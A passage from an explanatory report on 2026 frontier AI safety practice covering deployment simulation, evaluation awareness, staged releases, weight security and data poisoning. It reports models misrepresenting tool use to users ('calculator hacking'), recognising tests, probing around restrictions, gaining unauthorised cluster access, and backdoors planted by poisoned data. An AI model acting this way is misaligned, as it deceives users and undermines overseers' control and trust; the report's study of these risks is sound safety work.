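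Much of the profile covers only "reasonably foreseeable" risks, so it adds a separate procedure for responding to previously unknown risks once somebody has found them. This procedure allows for failures in scanning, which developers should probably plan for more often than they do.

### Replaying real conversations

Workshops only find problems that participants can imagine. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes Deployment Simulation, a method that depends less on imagination. Staff take recent conversations with an older model, delete its last reply and have the new model write a replacement. Automatic graders search the new replies for unfamiliar kinds of bad behaviour and count instances of familiar kinds. After release, the same graders review real conversations, which shows how accurate the predictions were.

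The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. OpenAI removed identifying details and included only conversations from users who let it use their data to improve models. The graders tracked 20 kinds of bad behaviour, such as lying about tools. The median prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical prediction would be 15 or about 6.7. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger.

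Whether 1.5 is good depends on the alternative. The full paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, compares the method with assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like the model before it. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, barely better than chance, and was no more accurate overall. It did better on the behaviours that changed a lot, where it was closer for 8 of 11. It also beat OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common, getting 12 of 13 large changes right compared with 7 for the prompts.

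The unexpected behaviour in the study was "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while presenting this to the user as a search. OpenAI says the method would have caught this before release, but Williams and colleagues ran the audit on GPT-5.1 afterwards, so this is one success in hindsight, with a fairly common behaviour. The method then greatly underestimated calculator hacking in GPT-5.4, predicting 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies when the real rate was 35.2. The paper attributes most of the method's large errors to differences between the simulated and the real software, which engineers can probably fix.

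OpenAI has also tried the method on about 120,000 coding sessions by its own employees. Another model simulated the tools, so the new model could be tested as an agent without touching a live system, which is very attractive after the summer's incidents. When the simulating model had enough information, a model trying to tell real sessions from simulated ones did no better than chance.

Outsiders can't easily do the same, since OpenAI and other developers usually can't share private conversations with them. When Williams and colleagues instead used 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, which is still accurate enough for a rough outside check.

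The larger limitation is that the method relies on old conversations, so it may never reveal a new ability that no user has asked for. It also can't reliably measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. OpenAI therefore uses the simulation to supplement red teaming and targeted tests.

### The weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had discovered flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that keep internet traffic secure. The two companies made their discoveries independently, during tests of models they had not released. The flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so they are as old as the methods. The companies said that the public faced no immediate threat and that the newer post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics, are unaffected.

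The companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. The public first heard on 2 December, when US agencies mentioned discoveries by American companies but did not name the companies. The companies have withheld their methods, the exact dates and the names of the affected algorithms. They have restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and brought forward their own switch to the new standards to the first half of 2027.

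By then, this was probably not a novel risk in the strict sense. Anthropic had published its results on HAWK and AES in July, and *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (Pimpale, 2026) warned in September that AI might break the mathematics behind public-key encryption. Both companies were deliberately testing for this ability. At another developer, the risk could easily have been novel. Meta's April framework lists three cybersecurity outcomes: break-ins, flaws in popular software and large-scale fraud. A weakness in the mathematics of encryption doesn't fit any of them well. It differs from a software flaw, which the software's maker can patch, because everyone who uses a broken algorithm has to replace it.

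The case is hard because the test itself produced something dangerous. A model can show that it understands biological weapons without anyone making one, but the only convincing evidence that a model can find a new weakness in a cipher is the weakness itself, which the company then has to keep secret. A developer should therefore decide who may see the results, and whom to contact, before running the test.

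Rating the severity was difficult even for people who knew the details. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), three federal bodies said on 2 December that there was no immediate and widespread threat. One of them, the National Security Agency (NSA), issued a notice the same day describing "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The two statements may be compatible, since a threat can be serious without being immediate, but they give a bank little guidance on how fast to act.

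Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer at MIT, published *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) the day before the companies' announcement. She supports careful disclosure of anything that threatens systems in use, especially when defenders need time, but objects to slowing the research itself. She argues that cryptography earns trust by surviving attacks, and that nobody can assume discoveries will stay within one country or a few AI companies. She discloses in the article that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which gives her a commercial interest in more cryptography, though her argument doesn't depend on that interest.

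Her distinction matters because *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the agency had been trying to slow the companies' work. The NSA disputes reports that it asked for a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

Goldwasser seems right about the research, because stopping it would have deprived defenders of their head start. Nobody has shown that the best downloadable models are as many months behind in mathematics as they are in hacking, but if they are, outsiders could repeat the discoveries in the first half of 2027, just as the two companies finish switching.

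The secrecy is easier to justify here than usual, because defenders can switch to the post-quantum standards without knowing which of the old algorithms is weak. But an organisation that can't replace everything by next summer doesn't know what to replace first. The Rupture Brief points out that bitcoin's signatures rest on elliptic-curve mathematics, and that the companies' statement leaves open whether that mathematics is affected. The secrecy also prevents independent cryptographers from checking how serious the findings are. Telling a few of them in confidence would help, and would be closer to the Partnership on AI's advice to work with academics as well as governments.

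### What a scan can miss

A failed test shows only that the testers didn't get the model to do something. They may have given it too little time, the wrong tools or a badly worded task. Finding a flaw in a cipher can take a great deal of computing, for example, so a ten-minute test would probably find nothing. The standard response is to use generous budgets, repeated attempts and copies of the model trained never to refuse, as Meta does. In one of Meta's hacking tests, the model passes an exercise if any of ten attempts succeeds. These methods make testers less likely to miss an ability, but someone outside the company could still find a better method a month later.

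Models also recognise tests. When Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 records of traditional tests and asked whether they came from a test or from real use, it picked "test" at least 98.9% of the time, mostly because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions. It picked "test" for only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. There are also signs that models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a forum post, discusses Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, which used readings of the model's internal activity. In 43% of the transcripts, the readings linked the model's belief that it was in a test to a concrete choice it made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The post criticises Anthropic for giving almost no idea of how much this changed the model's behaviour or in which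 direction.

When a model may recognise that it is being tested, replaying real conversations is a good way to test its everyday behaviour. This helps much less with rare and dangerous tasks, because few real conversations involve them. For those tasks, developers can make the tests more realistic and examine the model's internals for signs that it is holding back. Whether the model recognises the test matters less when the test measures only ability, because the only concern then is that the model might fail on purpose.

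In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold for biological weapons, but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance. A test measures only the current model. A score just below the threshold is a warning about the next model if ability rises smoothly, but the last score before a sudden jump may look ordinary.

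Developers can test more checkpoints, so that they at least notice a jump in ability within days. That is soon enough to stop a release, but may be too late for a model already running inside the company. Developers can also add safeguards before test results show they are needed, and try to forecast abilities from smaller models.

The cryptography findings partly support Mowshowitz, whose post *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (2026) treats them as an example of AI working things out in ways that people did not anticipate. That is a little too strong, given the warning in July. Anyone following the July results could have guessed that more serious findings would follow, but hardly anyone would have guessed how soon. In July the models were weakening a new signature scheme and a cut-down cipher, and just over four months later two companies announced weaknesses in cryptography that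 protects the internet.

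## Responsible iteration from small tests to limited release

Under responsible iteration, the second practice on the Partnership on AI's list, a developer increases the size of its models and the number of their users in steps, and looks for problems at each step before taking the next. The aim is that if a model turns out to be more capable than expected, few people are using it and the developer can still change it.

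The baseline in Partnership on AI's checklist has four parts. A developer should:

- forecast what the model will be able to do, and the likely outcomes, before development begins;
- start on a smaller scale, test for risks, fix the problems it finds and update the forecast;
- try the model in limited, experimental settings before considering a full release;
- adapt the release to what it has learned.

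Developers iterate internally by testing and fixing the model inside the company, and externally by trying it with a limited number of outside users. The drafters admit that the practice is little explored, so it is strange that the baseline doesn't include keeping a record of each round. Without that record, a developer can't easily check its forecasts against the results.

Companies also launch products gradually for commercial reasons, such as a shortage of computing power or a wish to reward the customers who pay most. From outside, such a launch can look like external iteration. But in external iteration, the developer studies the model's effects, and a bad result can delay or cancel the next step. A good way to tell the two apart is to check whether the company wrote down beforehand which results would make it stop.

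### Forecasting from smaller models

Before training a large model, a developer can estimate how it will perform by training much smaller models in the same way and extrapolating from them. The easiest quantity to extrapolate is the training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. It is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the piece that came next.

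As computing power grows, the loss usually follows a power law:

L(C) = E + a × C^(−b)

Here C is the computing power used in training, and E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited computing power, because text is never fully predictable. The developer estimates E, a and b from the small models.

Suppose three test runs use 1, 10 and 100 units of computing power and end with losses of 2.70, 2.50 and 2.34 (invented numbers). The first tenfold increase in computing power reduced the loss by 0.20, and the second reduced it by 0.16, which is 0.8 times as much. If this pattern holds, the next two tenfold increases will reduce the loss by about 0.13 and 0.10, and the full run of 10,000 units will end at a loss of about 2.11. The formula for these runs is L(C) = 1.70 + C^(−0.097), where L is the loss and C is the computing power.

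Forecasts like this can be very accurate. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. A loss that drifts from the predicted curve is also an early sign of a bug or bad data.

But the loss reveals little about what a model will be able to do. In the example, the drop from 2.34 to 2.11 means that the model typically gives the correct next piece a probability of about 12%, up from about 10%. Nobody could tell from this whether the model will be able to break into a company's network.

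One reason is that the loss is an average over a huge number of predictions, so chance variations cancel out. A particular ability may depend on a tiny share of the text, so a large improvement on that text would barely change the average.

Many dangerous tasks also take a long series of correct steps. Take a break-in that needs 20 steps in a row, with no chance to recover from a mistake:

| Success rate per step | Chance of completing all 20 steps |
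|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Someone who measures only completed break-ins would see no progress for a long time and then a sudden jump, even though the model was improving steadily at each step of the break-in. Testers can partly solve this by scoring the steps separately, because they can extrapolate from those scores even when every small model fails the full task. This requires knowing the steps in advance, and a capable model may find a different route. A model that notices and corrects its mistakes will also do better than the table shows.

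The curve is also limited to pretraining. Reinforcement learning after pretraining can add abilities that the loss did not predict, and so can better tools.

A capability forecast should be a range, and the developer should decide in advance what to do if the model falls outside it. For instance, a company might expect its next model to complete 10–40% of a set of hacking exercises, and prepare its security for 40%. If a half-trained checkpoint already completes 50%, the company should pause training until its security catches up. METR wants companies to publish how they make such decisions about scaling up. That would make it harder for a company to widen the range after seeing the result.

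### What a clean trial can show

Suppose a developer lets selected customers try a model and sees no serious failures in 10,000 sessions. How safe is the model?

If the true failure rate is *p* and the sessions are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* sessions is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true rate were higher than that, the trial would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Statisticians therefore call 3/n the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

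For 10,000 clean sessions, the bound is 3 in 10,000. If the public then uses the model for 100 million sessions, the trial result is compatible with up to about 30,000 failures. The real number might be zero, but the trial is too small to show it. To bring the bound down to 100 failures in 100 million sessions, the developer would need 3 million clean sessions.

Thirty thousand failures would be a nuisance if they were slightly misleading search reports, but a disaster if they were deleted customer databases. Even one failure would be too many if it helped someone release a pathogen, and no limited trial could be large enough to rule that out. For harms that severe, developers need other evidence, such as tests of whether the model could give such help at all.

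The calculation also relies on several assumptions, and a change in how people use the model can break most of them.

Results from a trial apply after release only if people use the model in similar ways. Vetted security professionals rarely try to trick a model into helping with a crime, but some members of the public will. People may also give the model longer tasks or connect it to systems that nobody in the trial used.

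The bound is valid only if failures are independent. After a public release, one person can post a way past the safeguards online, and thousands of others can then use it. The trial may also provide less evidence than the number of sessions suggests. If 100 customers each run the same routine task 100 times, the 10,000 sessions provide closer to the evidence of 100 independent trials, and the bound rises from 0.03% to about 3%.

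The bound holds only if the developer notices every failure and the model stays the same. If the developer's monitors catch only half of the failures, the bound doubles, from 30,000 possible failures to 60,000. Strictly speaking, each update resets the count to zero, though most of the evidence probably still applies after a small update.

Almost all of these problems raise the true bound, so developers should treat 3/n as the best case. A trial is much better at finding problems than at showing there are none.

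### OpenAI pauses a long-running model

OpenAI's handling of a model built to work alone for long periods shows internal iteration finding such problems. The model had already disproved a famous conjecture in geometry, the Erdős unit distance conjecture. In July 2026, OpenAI described how it had handled the model's use by staff:

1. It gave the model to a limited number of staff and monitored their use.
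2. It found failures that its existing tests had missed. The model kept looking for ways around restrictions that had made earlier models give up, sometimes through steps that each looked harmless.
3. It paused internal access.
4. It turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. It also built a monitor that reviews the whole course of a task and can stop it.
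5. It replayed a small set of the tasks in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards switched on. They caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity.
6. It restored limited access under continued monitoring.

OpenAI reported no serious evasion of the safeguards over the next several weeks. The company had started with a deliberately strict version of the monitor and was adjusting it to interrupt people less often.

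OpenAI acted in the right order. It found the problem while few people were using the model, withdrew the model, and tested the fix before restoring access. The new tests were also more useful than tests based on imagined cases, because OpenAI found that improving a model's results on them led to safer behaviour in real use.

It is harder to judge how well the fix worked. OpenAI didn't report the number of sessions, so outsiders can't calculate even the 3/n bound for those quiet weeks. A replay doesn't always produce the same behaviour, so some of the improvement in step 5 may be due to chance. When the monitor stops a task, the user decides whether to continue, and a user who wants the task finished has a reason to let it continue.

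OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the day its staff traced the attack on Hugging Face to the company's own tests. Iteration protects only the activities a developer includes in it. OpenAI had built close monitoring for staff use of one model but ran its hacking tests with much less monitoring.

### Limited-access releases in 2026

An earlier example of external iteration is OpenAI's text generator GPT-2. OpenAI announced it in early 2019 but said the full model was too dangerous to release immediately. Tech Brew's *Calculated risks* reports that the company feared a flood of fake news, spam and impersonation scams. OpenAI published larger and larger versions over the following months and the full model that November. It staged the release by model size instead of by user because anyone could download the weights, and it couldn't withdraw a version after publishing it.

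Tech Brew considers the fears well-founded, given how much AI-written junk is now online. But most of that junk presumably comes from later and much better models, so it doesn't show that delaying GPT-2 helped.

In 2026, three companies restricted access to models, mainly because of the models' hacking abilities. The companies could choose who used the models because outsiders reached them through an interface.

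Anthropic went first. Its staff had been using a first version of Mythos since 24 February, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay on a blog linked to the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress. In April the company gave Mythos Preview to about 150 organisations to give defenders a head start on attackers, though some people gained access without authorisation. Within weeks, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos. The White House, which had promised on taking office to free AI from government constraints, was considering a formal role in vetting new models before release. Anthropic released a safeguarded version, Fable 5, to the public in June.

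OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber a week after Mythos Preview. The model is a version of OpenAI's flagship, trained for security work and given fewer guardrails. OpenAI gave it first to a vetted group of security vendors and researchers. Tech Brew reports that OpenAI was also expanding its programme for verified security users to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, with the new model reserved for the highest tiers.

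Anthropic held back its model because it was worried about an ability that no public model had. OpenAI was mostly restricting access to a model that refused fewer requests, so anyone who could get around the standard model's refusals would have had much of what GPT-5.4-Cyber offered. OpenAI's tiers also look more like a permanent arrangement than a step towards a public launch. That is reasonable for a tool that only security professionals need, but the Partnership on AI's advice is about trials before a possible full release.

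Google came closest to following that advice with Gemini 4 Argon. On 30 September, Google said it would withhold the model from the public for the time being, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Schenck's *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported that Google first gave access to a very small group of testers working on cyber defence, and would widen it once satisfied that the model was robust enough. Business customers paying for the programming interface and subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan were next in line, according to Kanchwala's *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* (2026). On 13 October, Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) announced access for developers, companies, scientists and consumers.

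The first step was clearly a safety trial, with a condition for moving to the next step. Giving priority to paying customers was at least partly commercial, because paying for a subscription doesn't show that someone is trustworthy.

Thirteen days with a small group also provides very little evidence about use by the general public. It could reveal a common failure, and cyber defenders are good at finding weak safeguards. But defenders don't use a model the way consumers do, and the 3/n bound for such a small group can't be very low, so most of Google's confidence must have come from its own tests.

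None of these releases could keep the ability rare for long. Tech Brew notes that downloadable models tend to catch up with closed ones within months, and AISI estimates a gap of four to seven months for hacking. A limited release is therefore most useful if the selected users spend those months fixing things that everybody depends on.

### A waiting period before internal use

All three companies delayed public use but let their own staff use the models earlier, and staff use revealed the failures of OpenAI's long-running model. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong by Anna Wang (annawang, 2026), proposes a fixed delay for employees too.

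The developer would regularly save checkpoints during training and send an auditor the hash of each one. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the exact weights, so the developer couldn't later swap in a different model. For a set period afterward, staff could use that checkpoint only for safety testing. A legislature would set the period, starting at 10 calendar days and possibly rising to 90, because some problems, such as those in long tasks or large groups of agents, take longer to appear.

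Training would continue during the wait. If a developer filed a checkpoint every week and X was 10, the newest model available to staff would always be 10 to 17 days old. Wang considered blocking the next stage of training as well but decided against it, because a block would give developers a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing. Researchers would also keep finding better methods during the pause in training and could apply them all at once when it ended.

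The rule would cover a family of models once any of its checkpoints was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. Models below a minimum capability level would be exempt. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early, such as a corrected model that could stop a harmful one, to deal with a specific incident.

An advantage of a fixed period is that nobody has to argue for it each time. A safety team that asks for another week has to defend the request against colleagues who want the model now. Under Wang's rule, finishing the tests early gains a company nothing, so it may as well use the remaining days for more tests.

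An auditor can use the hash to confirm which weights the developer filed, but would also need access to the company's usage records to see who has been running them.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes a narrower rule in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He rejects stopping AI development but wants laws that limit its speed. For the first 60 to 90 days, a company couldn't use a significantly more capable model to improve the abilities of future models, and a government agency could lengthen that period. Staff could still use the model for other work, which Wang's rule would forbid.

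Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic will voluntarily try a 14-day version. Fourteen days is short even for testing, since it includes only 10 business days. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes the EU's code of practice, which describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluation methods. METR got access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August 2025 and spent three of those weeks on active testing. A company can shorten the work by testing earlier checkpoints, but only if they resemble the final one.

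As a way to slow AI development, the wait would do more than its length suggests, though still not very much. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, and Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated how far waits of different lengths would push back future milestones:

| Wait | AI research fully automated (Lifland) | Nearly all white-collar work automated (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
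|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 days (Lifland: 60–90) | About 2 months later | 3.5–5 months later | 126 days later |

The two sets of estimates agree fairly well, but this is weak confirmation because both come from the AI Futures Project's own model of how AI progress might accelerate. Lifland gives medians of very wide ranges and generously assumes that the longer wait would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement.

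Gould and Bostock explain that the effect is so limited because researchers spend the wait working with their best existing model, which is only slightly worse. Delaying the start of training appears to achieve even less. Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. In Lifland's model, this delays the arrival of dangerous abilities by only two or three days, although he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

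In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) is scathing about the 14-day wait. He supposes that six more generations of Claude will pass before humans lose control, and multiplies 6 by 14 to get 84 days of extra life. He assumes no progress during each wait, so his figure is more generous to Anthropic than the 37 days in the table. His calculation is a fair objection to presenting the wait as a solution to runaway progress. But Anthropic calls it an experiment and a small first step, and a company can learn from a 14-day trial whether a longer wait would work.

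### Who loses from limits and delays

Limited access favours the organisations that get it. A bank with Mythos Preview could search its own systems for flaws months before a smaller bank that Anthropic hadn't chosen, and attackers may target the smaller bank instead. The developer decides who gets this protection, and it has commercial reasons to pick its best customers.

*Beware delaying public deployment* makes a broader case against holding models back. It argues that the crucial moment comes when a company uses a model to build its successor, because a model with bad goals could pass them on. By the time the successor is ready for release, it may be too late to intervene. Delaying only the public release doesn't prevent this, and it also concentrates power in the company, leaves society less time to react, and keeps outside safety researchers from studying and working with the best models.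 The author thinks a release to a few partners loses most of the benefits of a public one, and tentatively concludes that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it.

That conclusion goes too far for a model whose main new ability was breaking into computers. The author concedes that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, at least for the first models that could enable a catastrophe. A public release also lets rival developers use the model for their own research or train on its answers, and the author considers this plausibly the biggest drawback.

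The unfairness is also smaller when the selected users maintain systems that others rely on. If the maker of a popular operating system finds and fixes a flaw, the small bank is safer too. Developers should therefore choose users by what they protect, publish the criteria, and set a date for reviewing the restriction. Giving access to thousands of verified individuals, as OpenAI does, is less open to the charge of favouritism than limiting it to 150 organisations, although each extra user makes a leak more likely.

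The essay's advice is not to delay public release unless the company also slows development and internal use. A waiting period before staff can use the model fits this advice well. If the public release date stays the same, the waiting period shortens the time when only the company can use the model.

The other main objection is that waiting slows safety work too. Safety researchers use AI models to write code, run experiments and look for flaws, and the newest model is usually the best at these tasks. Wang's rule would let them test the new model but not use it as an assistant on other projects. Amodei's version avoids this problem by restricting only capabilities research. The boundary between safety and capabilities research would be hard to enforce, though, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful.

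Short waits probably do little harm to safety work. If capabilities research barely slows down because the previous model is nearly as good, safety research should barely slow down either. It is inconsistent to argue both that a 14-day wait is too weak to slow development and that it would cripple safety work. A wait of 90 days or more could do more harm because models now improve so quickly.

A more serious difficulty is that tests can miss problems that appear in ordinary work, as happened when a few OpenAI employees used the company's long-running model. A rule that allowed only testing could delay such discoveries until the wait was over and far more staff had the model. The simplest remedy is to count a small, monitored employee trial as safety testing, with a strict limit on the number of users so that the trial doesn't turn into normal use.

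## Upstream security: data, code, suppliers and model weights

A limited release or a waiting period works only while the developer controls who can run the model. To keep that control, developers need upstream security, the third practice on the Partnership on AI's list. It covers the data, code, suppliers and staff access involved in building a model, as well as the resulting weights. Some attackers want to steal the model, and others want to tamper with it during development.

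### From training data to finished weights

A developer collects much of its training data from the public web and buys or commissions the rest. Someone who edits web pages or works for a data contractor could plant material that teaches the model hidden behaviour, an attack called data poisoning.

The developer then trains the model with its own software and a lot of third-party software. One flaw in a third-party program can let an intruder in. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the US research organisation RAND (2024), gives the example of LastPass, a password manager. The attack began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer, for which a fix had existed for more than two years. AI models can now attack through software too. During a test, Mythos 5 published a malicious program that ran on 15 real systems.

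Suppliers provide chips, data centres, cloud services and testing. A chip can arrive with a hidden modification, and someone else can obtain a contractor's login.

Employees can copy the weights, give in to bribery or blackmail, or have their passwords stolen. The experts RAND interviewed generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk. A model working inside the company can also act as an insider. In July, for example, OpenAI's models gained full administrator access to one of the company's research clusters.

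By the end of training, the results of all this work are in one set of files, the weights.

Misuse by users is a separate problem. Someone who tricks Fable 5.2 into helping with a crime is using access that Anthropic meant to give, and the defences are refusals, filters and monitoring. An upstream attacker gains access to something the developer never meant to share, or corrupts what goes into the model. One borderline case is a customer who collects a model's answers in bulk and trains an imitation on them. The customer has permission to ask the questions, but RAND includes this among the ways of stealing a model.

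When a company reports on its security work, it is easy to confuse protecting model weights with preventing misuse. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* announced an automated attack system that matched or beat the best human bug hunters in all 24 comparisons, in one or two days instead of weeks or months. The system was attacking the filters that stop users from getting help with biological weapons, so the result is not evidence about whether someone could steal the weights.

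### Why theft defeats a restricted release

Running a frontier model costs far less than training one. RAND cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4, and an estimated cost of under half a cent to generate a thousand tokens (word pieces). Someone who stole a model's weights could therefore generate about two billion tokens, or 1.5 billion words, with $10,000 of computing power. The thief would also need to know the model's architecture, but could perhaps work this out from the weights.

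Nobody can undo the theft of model weights, because the thief can make any number of copies and the developer can't find them all. By RAND's count, one leading model, or perhaps two, had leaked permanently by 2024. The models came from Meta and the French company Mistral.

Restricted release works only while every copy of the model runs on machines that the developer controls. Someone with the weights can run the model without the developer's interface and remove the safeguards trained into it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that a thief could then redistribute the unrestricted version at scale. This would in effect be an open release, and the developer might not know it had happened.

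Fable and Mythos share one underlying model, so a thief who took the weights behind Fable would probably end up with something close to Mythos, or worse.

### RAND's five levels

How secure model weights are depends on who is trying to steal them. RAND interviewed more than 30 experts, listed 38 ways to steal weights, and estimated which kinds of attacker could use each one. It then defined five security levels by the kinds of attacker a system should be able to stop. Most later discussion uses this scale.

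| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop | Examples of suggested measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Two-step login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews, bug bounties |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Few people with access, and only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data |
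| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers of defence |

RAND defines each security level by the attackers it stops. The measures listed for a level are only a rough guide to what stopping them would take, and RAND warns against treating them as a compliance standard. Strength in one area doesn't make up for weakness in another, since a thief needs only one way in. For example, excellent software security won't protect the weights if someone leaves a copy on a poorly protected machine.

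The experts agreed on the lower levels but disagreed sharply about the top two. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

Each level also requires more as attackers become more capable. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, reports that the time from discovering a software flaw to confirming a way to exploit it has fallen from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours. Criminals with good AI models can probably do things that only states could do in 2024, so a company that reached SL3 that year and changed nothing may no longer meet it.

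### The levels companies aim at

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses RAND's scale most directly. For models that reach its thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation, Google recommends "Security Level 2+", SL2 with extra protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals. It recommends SL3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI development, and SL4 for one that could replace any of Google's teams working on AI capabilities. Google says its actual security may often be higher.

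Google's reasons for stopping at 2+ are debatable. For biological and similar weapons, it argues that the people who would gain most from the model have few resources and are unlikely to be able to steal it. But a more skilled group could steal the weights and sell or publish them, which would put them in the hands of even the least skilled users. For cyberattacks, Google argues that automated defence and adaptation by society make the cost of higher security unnecessary. That is more plausible if defenders have time to adapt, but a theft may give them no warning.

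Anthropic's ASL-3 standard is easy to confuse with RAND's SL3. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's description of the attackers ASL-3 covers: criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. ASL-3 doesn't cover a state that develops a new attack specifically for Anthropic. The paper criticises Anthropic for setting no measurable target for these protections. In its roadmap, Anthropic aims to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", but says it can't guarantee any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. It plans to greatly strengthen the security of its internal systems by July 2027.

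OpenAI describes its controls in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* without placing itself on RAND's scale.

The most ambitious target comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit whose technical group includes security engineers from frontier AI companies. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in March. They want companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, which would mean protection against an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

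Outsiders can only estimate companies' current security levels. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts them at roughly SL3. A speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that companies don't state their level publicly and that researchers sometimes still had weights on their laptops. The speaker expected the laptop practice to become rarer. A company where it still happens falls short of RAND's suggestions for SL2, regardless of its other protections.

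### How little poison is enough

RAND's levels cover theft, and its report leaves out poisoned training data. The main evidence on poisoning comes from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, for which they trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data.

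The planted behaviour was a backdoor, which appears only after a trigger. A particular phrase made the model produce gibberish, but otherwise it wrote normally. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The largest model trained on 20 tokens per parameter:

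13 billion × 20 = 260 billion tokens

420,000 ÷ 260 billion ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

That is about one token in 620,000. For the smallest model at the same ratio, the share was 0.0035%, over 20 times as large, yet the attack worked about equally well. Its success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the data.

Researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that changes to Wikipedia alone could affect 0.27% of one widely used training set, about 1,700 times the share that was enough to poison a model in their experiments.

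Gibberish output is a nuisance, and the researchers chose it because it is easy to measure during pretraining. In separate experiments, they poisoned the fine-tuning data of Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo so that the models complied with harmful requests when a prompt contained the trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most.

These results don't show that 250 documents could corrupt a finished frontier model. The models were small by current standards, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. They did find that more training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor. A complicated behaviour, such as sabotaging code only at a particular company, might also require far more poisoned documents. Poisoning on this scale takes few resources, but it is unclear what an attacker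 could achieve with it.

### When clean data makes it worse

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that clean data sometimes activates poison, which is worse than failing to dilute it.

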